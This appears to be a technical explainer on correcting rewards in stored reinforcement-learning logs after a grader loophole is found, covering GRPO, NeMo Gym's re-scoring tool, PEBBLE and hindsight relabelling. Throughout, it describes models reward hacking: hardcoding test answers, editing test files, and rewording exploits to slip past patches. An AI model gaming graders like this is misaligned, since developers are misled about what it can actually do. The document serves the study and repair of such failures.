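# Re-scoring logged training episodes after a reward loophole is found

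## What a logged episode contains and how it changed the weights

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. One complete attempt is an episode (also called a "rollout" in language-model papers), and its score is the reward. The grader can be a test suite that runs the model's code, a program that checks final answers in mathematics, or a second model that judges the attempt.

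A loophole is any way to earn reward from the grader without doing the intended task. For example, if a coding task asks for a sorting function and the tests try five particular lists, a program that stores the five sorted lists and sorts nothing will pass. An exploited episode is one that earned its reward through a loophole. Developers may find the loophole only after weeks of training. They can then re-score the stored episodes by repairing the grader and running it over them to replace the old rewards. Re-scoring takes little compute compared with generating the answers, according to NVIDIA's *Reverify Rollouts*, the guide to one re-scoring tool.

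It is harder to work out how the new rewards can help a model that has already learned from the old ones. That depends on what the log recorded and how each reward changed the weights, the adjustable numbers in the network that determine its behaviour.

### The record of one episode

A language model's episode starts with a prompt, followed by an answer that the model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy, so here the model is the policy and tokens are its actions. For a simulated robot, the actions might be motor commands, each recorded with the robot's state before and after.

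AReaL's *RolloutWorkflow Reference*, the documentation of an open-source training system, lists what the trainer receives for each answer: the tokens of the prompt and answer, a mask that marks which of them to train on, each token's log-probability when it was sampled, one reward for the whole sequence, and the version of the weights that produced each token. Recording the version for each token allows for a weight update partway through an answer. The version of the weights that produced an episode is its logging policy.

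The file that AReaL saves for debugging holds the prompt and answer as text, the reward, and the weight version at the start and end of the answer, but no log-probabilities. A developer can later use this file to re-score every answer and see which version of the model wrote it, but needs the old weights to recompute how probable the answer was under that version. Methods that train on old answers generally need that probability for the importance weight, which is the current policy's probability of an episode divided by the logging policy's.

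rLLM, another open-source training framework, stores log-probabilities with each step of an episode and also records which episodes the algorithm should compare with one another. The most common training algorithm for reasoning models scores each answer relative to the others in its group, so without the grouping nobody can work out what update a corrected reward would have produced. The group may also be smaller than the configuration file suggests. In AReaL, for example, a workflow can reject an episode, and the trainer then uses the remaining ones.

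### From a reward to a change of weights

Most language-model training of this kind uses a policy gradient, a family of methods that adjust the policy's probabilities directly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the core of it in one line:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, πθ(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and Δθ for the change in the weights. Moving the weights in the direction of the gradient term, ∇θ log πθ(a | s), makes the action more likely. Ψ is a numerical grade for the outcome. The update makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the update for an answer is the sum of the updates for its tokens.

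Ψ could be the reward itself, but with rewards of 0 and 1, only right answers would change the weights, and the estimate of the best direction would be very noisy. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, some notion of a normal score. A baseline that does not depend on the action reduces the noise without changing the expected direction of the update. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and its sign and size set the direction and size of the update.

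Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets its baseline from the model's other answers. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a separate network to predict the normal score, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO does without it. The trainer samples a group of answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and sets each answer's advantage to

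(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in an answer gets that same advantage. Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, object that this is inefficient because routine tokens get as much credit as the ones that decided the result. It also means the update can't separate a trick that exploits a loophole from the rest of the answer. Suppose an answer is 600 tokens long and the trick takes up 20 of them. The reward raises the probability of all 600, including any sensible reasoning, and a corrected reward would have lowered the probability of all 600.

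### Four answers, one of them exploited

Suppose the original grader gives four sampled answers to a prompt rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The first answer uses a loophole, and the second solves the task. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

The repaired grader gives 0, 1, 0 and 0. Now the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

| Answer | Old reward | Old advantage | Corrected reward | Corrected advantage | Difference |
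|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (exploited) | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.58 |
| 2 (honest, right) | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 | +0.73 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 | +0.42 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 | +0.42 |

Re-scoring changed only one reward, but all four advantages moved. As expected, the exploited answer had been pushed up when it should have been pushed down. The honest answer had also received too little credit, because the exploited answer had tied with it for the top score, and the two failed answers had been pushed down too far. A developer who deletes the exploited answer and leaves the other three as they are removes the largest error but keeps the three smaller ones.

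Subtracting the group mean is enough to make each answer's advantage depend on the other answers' rewards. The variant Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and its advantages go from +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 to −0.25, +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, so again all four change. The same happens with any baseline that averages over the group.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives an exact form of the GRPO update for right-or-wrong rewards, leaving aside the clipping and penalty terms that keep each step small. The update for one prompt is the group's standard deviation times a contrast, which is the average push direction of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. In the example, the old step was about the right size but went partly in the wrong direction. Correction lowers the standard deviation only from 0.5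 to 0.43, but it changes the contrast much more. The old update pointed from answers 3 and 4 towards answers 1 and 2, while the corrected one points from answers 1, 3 and 4 towards answer 2 alone.

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the formula gives each a multiplier of zero, and GRPO makes no update. Suppose the rewards were 1, 0, 0, 0 and the single success was an exploit. The old update strongly favoured the exploit (+1.73). The corrected rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, so the corrected group no longer favours the exploit, but it doesn't push against it either. If instead all four rewards were 1 and one of the answers was an exploit, the old group had no effect on the weights, while the corrected rewards (0, 1, 1, 1) push strongly against the exploit (−1.73).

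Groups without contrast are common even when the grader is sound. Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, with eight answers per prompt.

### Why editing the log leaves the model as it was

Changing a logged reward does not change the model, because the training program has already computed an update from the old reward and added it to the weights. The weights contain no record of the rewards used to train them. NVIDIA's tool saves answers and their rewards in one file when the episodes come in, and the guide describes the reward as "frozen there". Re-scoring writes a second file with new rewards but does not itself change the weights.

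*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training run in which each answer contributed to only one gradient step. To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the trainer sampled 16 answers per question and 8,192 answers per round, split them at random into 16 batches, and went through them once. The run continued past 8,200 steps, so if an answer from step 100 had exploited a loophole, thousands of later steps would have changed the weights by the time anybody inspected it.

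It would be convenient if one could work out the bad update and subtract it from the final weights. The later updates get in the way. Each of them started from weights that already included the bad one, and would have come out differently without it. The later episodes are also different, since the model that wrote them had already moved towards the exploit. (Both routes, through later updates and through later samples, appear in the formal analysis by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*.)

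The four-answer example shows how this can compound. After the old update, the model is more likely to produce answers like answer 1. Suppose that on the next similar prompt, three of its four answers use the loophole and the fourth is an honest failure. The old grader gives rewards of 1, 1, 1, 0, so the advantages are +0.58 for each exploit and −1.73 for the honest attempt, which is now penalised most. Re-scoring changes the rewards to 0, 0, 0, 0, and GRPO makes no update because every advantage is zero. A corrected update could still favour the good answer in the first group, but the second group has no good answer because the wrong reward in the first group made the exploit more common.

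### Where the reward sits, and when the learner reads it

The effect of correcting an episode's reward depends on whether a learner will train on that episode again. The three usual ways of organising reinforcement learning differ on this.

On-policy learning updates a model only on episodes that its current version has just produced. *Part 2*, OpenAI's 2018 primer on kinds of reinforcement-learning algorithm, classes PPO as on-policy, and GRPO as DeepSeek used it is on-policy too. The trainer reads each batch of episodes and rewards once or a few times, then drops it. Developers may keep a copy on disk, but the algorithm never reads it, so they have to build a way to get a corrected reward back into training.

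Off-policy learning can train a model on episodes that an earlier or different policy produced. A typical off-policy algorithm stores past episodes and their rewards in a replay buffer and may draw the same episode for training many times. If a stored reward is corrected, later draws use the new value, although earlier draws have already changed the weights. Many of these algorithms learn to predict the future reward of each action, so further training on the corrected buffer moves those predictions towards the new rewards. A completed policy-gradient step leaves no such prediction to revise.

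On-policy and off-policy training are harder to tell apart in practice than in their definitions. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, counts several common situations in language-model training as off-policy, including generating answers with slightly stale weights and training on answers from earlier versions of the model. The policy gradient still works in these cases in principle, as long as each old episode has its importance weight. Computing that weight requires the log-probabilities from when the answer was generated, so an on-policy run that didn't log them can't reuse its old answers for training this way.

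Offline learning starts from a fixed dataset and collects no new episodes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the dataset as a list of transitions, each with a state, an action, the next state and a reward, so the rewards are already recorded when training begins. If the developers correct the rewards before training, the policy is never trained on the wrong values. If they find the loophole afterwards, they can discard the policy and retrain from the corrected dataset. The episodes are as useful as before, because the discarded policy did not produce them. The logs of an on-policy run don't allow such a clean restart, because the policy's mistakes shaped the later episodes.

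*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that an offline learner has only its dataset, so it cannot find out what would have followed from actions that nobody took. Relabelling, which means training again on stored episodes with replaced rewards, has the same limit when the logs come from an on-policy run. Another problem is that the actions of an exploiting model determined what was logged.

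Three questions matter for any repair that starts from stored episodes. The first is whether the developers corrected all the rewards, only those a detector flagged, or only the most recent ones. The second is what the old rewards left in the weights, and whether the repair changes that or only stops it from growing. The third is which good behaviour the log lacks. A corrected reward can lower the ranking of a logged answer or raise that of a good one the old grader undervalued. In the second group of the example, three answers cheated and one failed, so there is no good answer to raise, and somebody would have to get a new one from a model or a person.

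## Running a corrected grader over stored episodes

Any repair that starts from stored episodes first needs corrected rewards for them. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, a toolkit for running the environments in which language models are trained and tested, has a re-scoring command called reverify. A developer might run it after raising a pass threshold or rewriting a judge model's instructions.

### From stored answers to new rewards

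The command needs two files from the original run. One contains the model's answers, and the other contains the information needed to grade each task, such as the options and correct answer for a multiple-choice question. NVIDIA requires both files because many graders omit this task information from their results.

The command starts the grader with its new settings, matches each answer to its task and checks that the grader is safe to replay. It then sends each matched pair to the grader and saves the rewards in a new file. The model that wrote the answers doesn't run again, so the old and new graders score the same answers, and a change in the average reward can't come from sampling new ones. If the grader uses a judge model, that model does run again and may give the same answer a different verdict.

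The command matches episodes by task number and attempt number. For episodes recorded by outside software, the developer has to supply a list that gives each file's task and attempt, because the command never matches by file name or row order. An answer paired with the wrong task would still get a reward, usually a believable 0. If the list also includes each file's SHA-256 hash, the command rejects any file whose contents have changed.

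### Graders that need a live sandbox

NVIDIA's *Verification Patterns* distinguishes graders that compare an answer with a known reference from graders that execute the agent's actions and check the outcome. Replay is simple for a comparison, because everything the grader needs is in the two files. Such a grader is stateless, meaning that its reward depends only on the row it receives and its own settings:

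reward = G(task, answer, settings)

A grader that executes code can be stateless too, if it can rebuild what it needs from the row. For example, it might run a stored database query against a fixed database. A stateful grader has one more input:

reward = G(task, answer, settings, session state)

The session state is what the episode left in its sandbox, the isolated computer on which an agent works. Suppose a coding agent edits a repository for an hour and ends with the message "I have fixed the bug". The grader then runs the tests in that sandbox. Months later, the log still has the message, but the sandbox is gone. If the grader runs its tests on a fresh copy of the repository, the bug is still there and the reward is 0, whether or not the agent fixed it. This doesn't cause a crash, because 0 is a valid reward. NVIDIA warns that such results "would be silently wrong".

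Replaying episodes without their edited files could cause large errors. If 400 of 1,000 stored episodes passed and 100 of those used a loophole, a correct re-scoring would leave 300 passes. A replay without the edited files might leave none, and the developer would conclude that every pass was an exploit. The replay can also hide exploits, because a repaired grader that looks for tampering with the test files will find the fresh sandbox's untouched files and flag none of the cheats.

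To prevent this, each grader carries one of three labels. A grader is "stateless" if its developer has confirmed that replay is safe, and "unsupported" if it reads session state that no longer exists. The default, "unknown", means that nobody has declared either. According to NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.rollout_reverification*, the reference page for the code, the command stops with an error unless every grader is labeled stateless. A developer can override this with a "force" option, which adds "unsafe_" to the name of the output file. NVIDIA suggests this as a way to get an approximate lower bound, but the bound holds only if missing state can lower an episode's score but never raise it.

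The developer sets the label, so a grader wrongly marked stateless will pass the check. A quick way to catch this is to replay the old grader first. If it doesn't reproduce the logged rewards, something it relied on is missing. A judge model won't match them exactly, but the mismatch rate gives a baseline. If the old judge disagrees with itself on 4% of episodes, a 5% change in rewards under a new judge prompt is little evidence that the prompt made a difference. This test can't show that a new grader is safe to replay if it reads something the old one ignored.

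Re-scoring only some episodes can also make their rewards inconsistent with the rest. NeMo Gym has a mode that re-runs the judge only where the original judge call failed and merges the results with the old scores. NVIDIA tells developers to keep the judge's configuration identical when they use it, because the merged file holds rewards from two gradings. A developer who re-scores only suspicious episodes with a stricter grader breaks that rule on purpose. The strict grader then scores some answers to a prompt and the lenient one scores others, although the algorithm computes each advantage by comparing their rewards.

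### What to save during training

These requirements tell a developer what the log has to contain before anybody knows of a loophole:

- The full answer, with every tool call and its result. NeMo Gym rejects outside recordings in which a call has no matching result.
- The grader's inputs for each task as they stood at the time. A link to a dataset is weaker, since somebody may later edit the dataset.
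- The task and attempt numbers, along with the group, weight version and log-probabilities that later training would need.
- The grader's code version and settings, and the exact judge model, so that the old rewards can be reproduced.
- A record of which attempts the trainer used. If a retry replaced an attempt, reverify won't re-score the run until the developer has exported the selected results.
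- For stateful graders, the final state of the sandbox, or at least every file the agent changed.

The sandbox state takes the most storage of any item and is the easiest to skip. Saving only the test output takes less, but then a developer can only reinterpret the old tests, not run new ones. Saving only what the original grader read is also not enough, because a loophole often depends on something the grader never looked at. For example, if an agent passed by editing the test file, the evidence is in that file.

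### Whether the new grader is right

Even if the replay is sound, the accuracy of the new scores depends on the new grader. To correct the log, the grader only has to score the stored episodes correctly, and those episodes can't change in response to it. A developer can check its scores against human labels, provided that the sample includes episodes that nobody had flagged. The grader has to meet a higher standard if it is used for continued training, because the model will learn to score highly on it. The log can't show how the model will behave then, because it contains only behaviour that earlier versions produced under the old grader.

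Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used exploits of a grader to repair it, then trained against it again. They first trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model, to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The grader was a reward model, a network trained on clinical psychologists' preferences between replies. They tracked real quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which a judge model rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6. Over 200 training steps the reward model's score kept rising, while MindEval peaked at 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 over the last 50 steps. By the end, about 60% of replies opened with "Okay".

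Baldo and colleagues' method, Dynalize, adds penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent episodes and describes any bad habit that the reward model seems to favour. A judge checks each new reply against the growing list of habits, and each match subtracts 0.5 points. With Dynalize, the late average on MindEval was 3.84. The model that wrote the penalties had also judged the benchmark, so the researchers had two other models rate the same conversations, and both sets of ratings showed at least as large a gain.

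Dynalize gave them a list of 20 habits and many episodes that showed those habits. To repair the grader, they built about 15,000 training pairs from this material. In each pair, the preferred reply had none of the listed habits and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the rejected reply to the same prompt had at least one habit. They added these pairs to the original set of about 30,000 examples, retrained the reward model, and trained a policy against it. The policy's MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

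Running Dynalize on the retrained reward model produced 15 penalties, most of them new. Many of the original 20 had targeted padding, such as long restatements of what the patient had said. The new list includes a penalty for the opposite fault, replies as short as "Night." that end a conversation without warmth. Some of the penalties might have changed anyway, since a language model writes a new list in each run, but the fall in MindEval doesn't depend on the list. The retrained model probably also kept some of the old one's biases, because the old one's scores had helped determine which replies were preferred.

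Ordinary testing did not reveal any of this. On the reward model's test set, the old version was right 78.48% of the time and the retrained version 78.61%.

Repairs lasted longer in the simulated control tasks of Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. One task is to give insulin to a diabetic patient under a reward that puts the cost of treatment first, and a policy trained on that reward sacrifices the patient's health to save money. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the flawed reward and adds a learned correction:

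repaired reward = original reward + correction

In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward and compares its episodes with those of a fixed reference policy. It then refits the correction to all the preferences collected so far. The training objective discourages any change to the reward for pairs that the original reward ranked correctly, and for misranked pairs it favours lowering the reward of the worse episode over raising that of the better one. The preferences were simulated from the true reward, with 361 to 6,241 comparisons a round depending on the task.

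Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained newly initialised policies on the finished rewards, because earlier work had found that learned rewards can fail when a new policy trains on them. In the insulin, traffic and pandemic-control tasks, the new policies came close to the best achievable performance. Longer training improved the pandemic policy and did the traffic policy no harm, but the insulin policy eventually got worse. A likely reason is that the correction was based only on behaviour that policies reach within the number of steps used in each round of the repair. This suggests training a new policy for about that many steps.

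The evidence is limited because the retraining test used three random seeds and took its labels from a true reward, which no real developer has. In each repair round, the policy started from the reference policy's weights in three tasks and from random weights in the fourth, a small grid world. So the results show how a repaired reward affects a policy that hasn't learned the loophole, but they don't show whether it can correct a policy that has.

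The grid world also shows why a log full of exploits is poor material for repairing a grader. The agent should water tomatoes, but if it stands on a sprinkler square, all the tomatoes look watered. Another method compared only episodes from the policy it was training, which always headed for the sprinkler. The better episodes happened to pass more tomatoes on the way, so the correction raised the reward for those few tomatoes and the policy never went to the rest. PBRR avoided this because its reference policy watered tomatoes elsewhere.

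### Exploits that follow the wording of a patch

Developers often repair a grader by adding a rule against the exploit they found. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested a long series of such rules. They wrote 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with known loopholes, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write plans that score well under them. A second model simulated each plan's consequences and scored it. After each iteration, the training system turned every successful exploit into a written patch and added it to the prompt. Any later plan that broke a patch earned no reward.

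In five of the systems based on real regulations they extended training from 10 iterations to 100.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches added | Iteration of best score | Plans passing at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

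By the last iteration the patches blocked almost every plan, but new loopholes kept turning up throughout. On drug patents and credit cards, Liu and colleagues found that later plans used the same underlying exploit, reworded to suit the patches. They attribute this to patches that barred an exploit's visible form but not its mechanism. One drug-patent patch limited repeated 30-month delays to a competitor's approval, others capped delays obtained through legal settlements, and later ones restricted lawsuits and reformulated drugs. Each closed one way to keep cheaper drugs off the market, but the next plan could use another.

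Adapting to this grader was easier than adapting to most because the model could read every patch in its prompt and the reward gave extra credit for beating the best score so far. A hidden test suite reveals less, though a model still learns from its rewards. Similar adaptation may have happened in the counselling experiment, where the model could not see the penalties. Five of the 20 penalties, added between steps 25 and 177, concern unrequested explanations of the psychology behind a symptom or an exercise, even though a filter was meant to reject overlapping entries.

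### Dating the spread of an exploit

A grader that would fail under further training can still be accurate enough to re-score the episodes of a finished run. The log records which weight version produced each answer, so a developer can plot the old and corrected rewards against training time. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume that re-scoring changed no fails to passes.

| Training step | Old pass rate | Corrected pass rate | Passes lost to correction |
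|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 31% | 30% | 1 point |
| 300 | 45% | 41% | 4 points |
| 500 | 58% | 44% | 14 points |
| 700 | 74% | 35% | 39 points |
| 900 | 85% | 22% | 63 points |

The old grader showed the model improving throughout training, but the corrected grader shows it peaking around step 500 and then getting worse as the exploit replaced honest work. The developer now has a better estimate of what the model could do, a rough idea of when the exploit began to spread, and a reason to look at the checkpoint (the saved weights) from step 500. In a real log, some episodes will also change from fail to pass. Counting these separately from the ones that change from pass to fail is useful because the two can cancel out in the average.

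Baldo and colleagues measured such a spread by giving 1,000 held-out conversations to saved checkpoints. Without penalties, the average number of listed habits per reply nearly tripled from the start of training to the end. This method keeps the prompts fixed but requires the checkpoints and new answers. Re-scoring a log requires neither, but the prompts change from step to step, which adds noise. Each of their training batches had 512 replies to 32 prompts. A pass rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points if all the replies were independent, but about 9 points if replies to the same prompt always passed or failed together, because the batch would then amount to only 32 observations. Averaging over neighbouring steps reduces the noise, and the gap between the old and corrected rates is usually steadier than either rate because both come from the same answers.

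The log is least reliable for determining when an exploit began. If a model uses a loophole once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 512 has about a 60% chance of containing no example. The model may therefore have learned the exploit before the first exploited episode in the log, and a checkpoint from before that episode may already have a small tendency to cheat.

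## Relabelling a replay buffer each time the reward changes: PEBBLE

In preference-based reinforcement learning, changing the grader in the middle of training is part of the method, whereas most developers do it only when something has gone wrong. The grader is a reward model fitted to people's judgements of which of two short clips shows better behaviour, and each new batch of judgements changes the scores it gives to old episodes. Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel designed PEBBLE (2021), an algorithm for simulated robots, to handle this problem. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE re-scores everything in its replay buffer and continues training on the new rewards.

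### One round of PEBBLE

Each transition in the buffer, meaning one step of an episode, gets its reward from the reward model, which predicts a number for each state and action. To fit the model to a person's choice between two clips, the algorithm adds up the predicted rewards over each clip and turns the totals, R₁ and R₂, into a probability:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

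If the predicted rewards total 3 for clip 1 and 2 for clip 2, the model gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being picked. If the person then picks clip 2, the fitting step lowers the predicted rewards in clip 1 and raises those in clip 2.

Training goes as follows:

1. Before anybody gives feedback, the robot explores, with a bonus for reaching varied states. Otherwise the first clips would show little but random twitching, and people's choices between them would teach the model almost nothing.
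2. A person compares pairs of clips, and the algorithm refits the reward model to the comparisons.
3. The new reward model scores every transition in the buffer, and its scores overwrite the old rewards.
4. The robot acts in the simulator. Each new transition enters the buffer with a reward from the current model.
5. The learner draws random batches from the buffer and updates two networks, a value function and the policy. After a set number of steps, the algorithm returns to step 2.

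The learner in step 5 is Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. Its value function, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For each transition in the batch, the learner moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the stored reward, s′ the next state, a′ the action that the current policy would take there, and γ a discount slightly below 1. This omits the bonus SAC adds for keeping the policy random. The policy then shifts towards the actions with the highest Q-values.

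This update can use data from any earlier policy. The simulator's next state s′ depends on the state s and the action a, not on which policy chose a. Only a′ depends on the policy, and the learner gets it from the current policy instead of the log. So PEBBLE doesn't need the old log-probabilities that replaying language-model answers generally requires. The reward is a separate term in the target, so a corrected reward can replace it without any other change.

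The estimate Q(s′, a′) can still be badly wrong if no earlier policy tried a′ in s′. PEBBLE's robot keeps acting, so it will eventually try an overrated action and discover the error, which a learner with a fixed dataset can't do.

### The on-policy alternative

Four years earlier, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with the same kind of reward model. They chose policy-gradient methods because they wanted a learner that could cope with a changing reward. Both methods they used are on-policy, so later updates don't use outdated rewards.

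The earlier updates stay in the weights, however, and Christiano and colleagues took precautions against them. On Atari they fitted the reward model for 200 passes over its first comparisons before the policy began to learn, to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy". For the robots they adjusted the exploration bonus, since their algorithm might otherwise explore too little as the reward changed. A policy that has settled on an exploit may likewise explore too little after somebody repairs its grader.

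They also tested a reward model that never changes after the start of training. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited the difference. On Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

On-policy training avoids stale rewards by discarding old experience, so it needs more interaction to learn. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared PEBBLE with the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, using scripted teachers in place of people. They rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO and gave it PEBBLE's exploration phase and clip-selection method. Over ten runs per setting, PEBBLE did better in most environments, with the largest gains on the robot-arm tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate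 the effect of relabelling, because the two methods also use different learners.

### Training with and without relabelling

The original PEBBLE paper has an ablation that adds relabelling and the exploration phase one at a time to see what each contributes. The task was to make a simulated four-legged robot walk, using 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher that never made mistakes. Relabelling improved performance significantly, and adding exploration then made learning faster and the final result better. This is good evidence that stale rewards hurt an off-policy learner, but it comes from a single task.

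A later experiment, in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is closer to the case of a known grading error. Its method, *Sub-optimal Data Pre-training* (SDP), starts the buffer off with poor episodes and gives every transition in them a reward of zero. These labels take little effort to produce but are slightly wrong, and the reward model normally soon overwrites them. When the researchers left the zeros frozen on a walking task, performance suffered, probably because the learner kept sampling the wrong rewards for the rest of training. So correcting only the newer part of a buffer may not be enough.

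The same researchers tried SDP with episodes from a fully trained agent, again labelled zero, and it failed. The reward model, which did the relabelling, had also been trained on those zeros. Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness in PEBBLE and the on-policy method, which both often performed poorly when the scripted teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Relabelling applies the current grader's errors to every stored transition, including ones that an earlier grader had scored correctly.

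### What stays in the networks

Even if every reward in the buffer is now right, the value function and the policy can take a while to fit the new rewards.

Suppose an exploit takes three actions, A, then B, then C, and only C earns a reward. The old grader gave C a reward of 1, and the repaired grader gives it 0. Without discounting, the learned value of each action is 1. Suppose also that each round of training moves every value halfway to its target.

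| Rounds after relabelling | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

C's value starts falling at once because its target is the corrected reward. B's target is the value of C, and A's is the value of B, so the correction reaches each earlier action one round later. After two rounds, the value of A, the first step of the exploit, has not changed. An exploit with a longer set-up would take longer to unlearn.

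The policy learns from the value function, so it lags too, and the robot may keep attempting the exploit for some time. These attempts can help, since each one enters the buffer with a correct reward. A developer who has a relabelled buffer but can't collect new episodes doesn't get this additional data.

The PEBBLE experiments also test an easier case than fixing a reward late in training. PEBBLE's reward model changes repeatedly from early in training, so the policy has little time to settle on any one version. If a developer finds a loophole near the end of a run, the rewards change all at once, and the policy may have relied on the loophole for most of its training.

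One remedy is to replace the old value function with a new one instead of refitting it. Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that learners of this kind tend to overfit to early feedback and then overestimate how well they will do. Their method, PoLiCER, monitors the value function's outputs and selectively resets it together with the reward model. It also asks people about clips that resemble the robot's current behaviour. PoLiCER beat earlier methods on walking and robot-arm tasks, though that result combines the effects of the reset and the new way of choosing clips. A developer with a stored log could do the same by hand by relabelling the buffer, discarding the value function and fitting a new one before letting the policy learn again.

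Relabelling became standard. RUNE, SURF and MRN, three successors to PEBBLE that mostly aim to learn more from each human comparison, all re-score the whole buffer after every reward update. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, names the computation this requires as the approach's main limitation. Re-scoring takes no extra human time, because the reward model does it. With a buffer of a million transitions, 50 reward updates would mean up to 50 million evaluations. That is manageable for a small network scoring robot states, but not if the grader has to run a test suite or a large judge model each time.

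### Relabelling the task instead of the reward

Hindsight relabelling changes an episode's task, whereas re-scoring keeps the task and changes only the reward. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the best-known version, Hindsight Experience Replay, in 2017. If a robot was supposed to push a block to one spot and pushed it to another, the algorithm also stores the episode as a successful attempt to reach the second spot. This works for the same reason as PEBBLE's relabelling. The goal doesn't affect how the block moves when pushed, so an off-policy learner can train on the same motion under a different goal.

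Two papers from 2020 extended the idea beyond goals that a robot either reaches or doesn't. Both look for the task to which a stored episode would be a good solution. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, showed that this is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour what reward an agent was pursuing. Their method, HIPI, gives each candidate task a probability:

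P(task | episode) ∝ P(task) · exp(episode's reward on the task − log Z(task))

Z(task) is larger for tasks on which high rewards are easy to get. Suppose typical episodes earn 100 on task A and 10 on task B, and a stored episode would earn 95 on A and 14 on B. If the algorithm compared raw rewards, it would assign this episode to A, along with nearly everything else in the buffer. Subtracting log Z makes it tend to choose B instead, because the episode is unusually good for that task.

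On six goal-reaching tasks, HIPI learned at least as fast as every alternative, and on very sparse versions of two of them it was the only method that learned. Relabelling with random tasks was often competitive when the researchers tuned the amount of training per episode, so some of the benefit comes from sharing data between tasks.

The algorithm in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) draws random candidate tasks, scores the new episode and a set of past episodes on each, and picks the task on which the new episode has the highest percentile. In five simulated environments it reached better final performance than the baselines, in some cases with as few as 20% of the interactions. A faster variant subtracts the value function's expected reward from the episode's reward instead of ranking it against past episodes, but it picks poor tasks where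 the value function is inaccurate. This variant would be a bad choice soon after a grader repair, when the value function still reflects the old rewards.

Hindsight relabelling can also make a loophole worse. An episode that exploits the loophole scores far above legitimate ones under the faulty grader, so both methods would tend to select it as a model solution to the task it exploits. Normalising by Z doesn't prevent this, because the loophole raises the reward of only some episodes. The grader therefore has to be correct before anyone uses it to choose tasks.

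Even with a sound grader, few exploited episodes are worth saving this way. For example, the program that stores five sorted lists correctly answers "print these five lists", but that task is not useful for training. The method suits policies that take the task as an input and have many related tasks to learn.

Bonin, Strickland and Durand (September 2026) found in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that hindsight relabelling can do damage there too. They trained policies that balance objectives such as speed and energy use according to weights given as an input. Relabelling replaces the requested weights with the balance that the episode achieved. But an episode in which a robot shuffles forward and falls over isn't a good example of any trade-off. Across four algorithms and nine simulated tasks, relabelling worsened results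 in 19 of the 36 combinations, by up to four standard deviations, and improved them in one.

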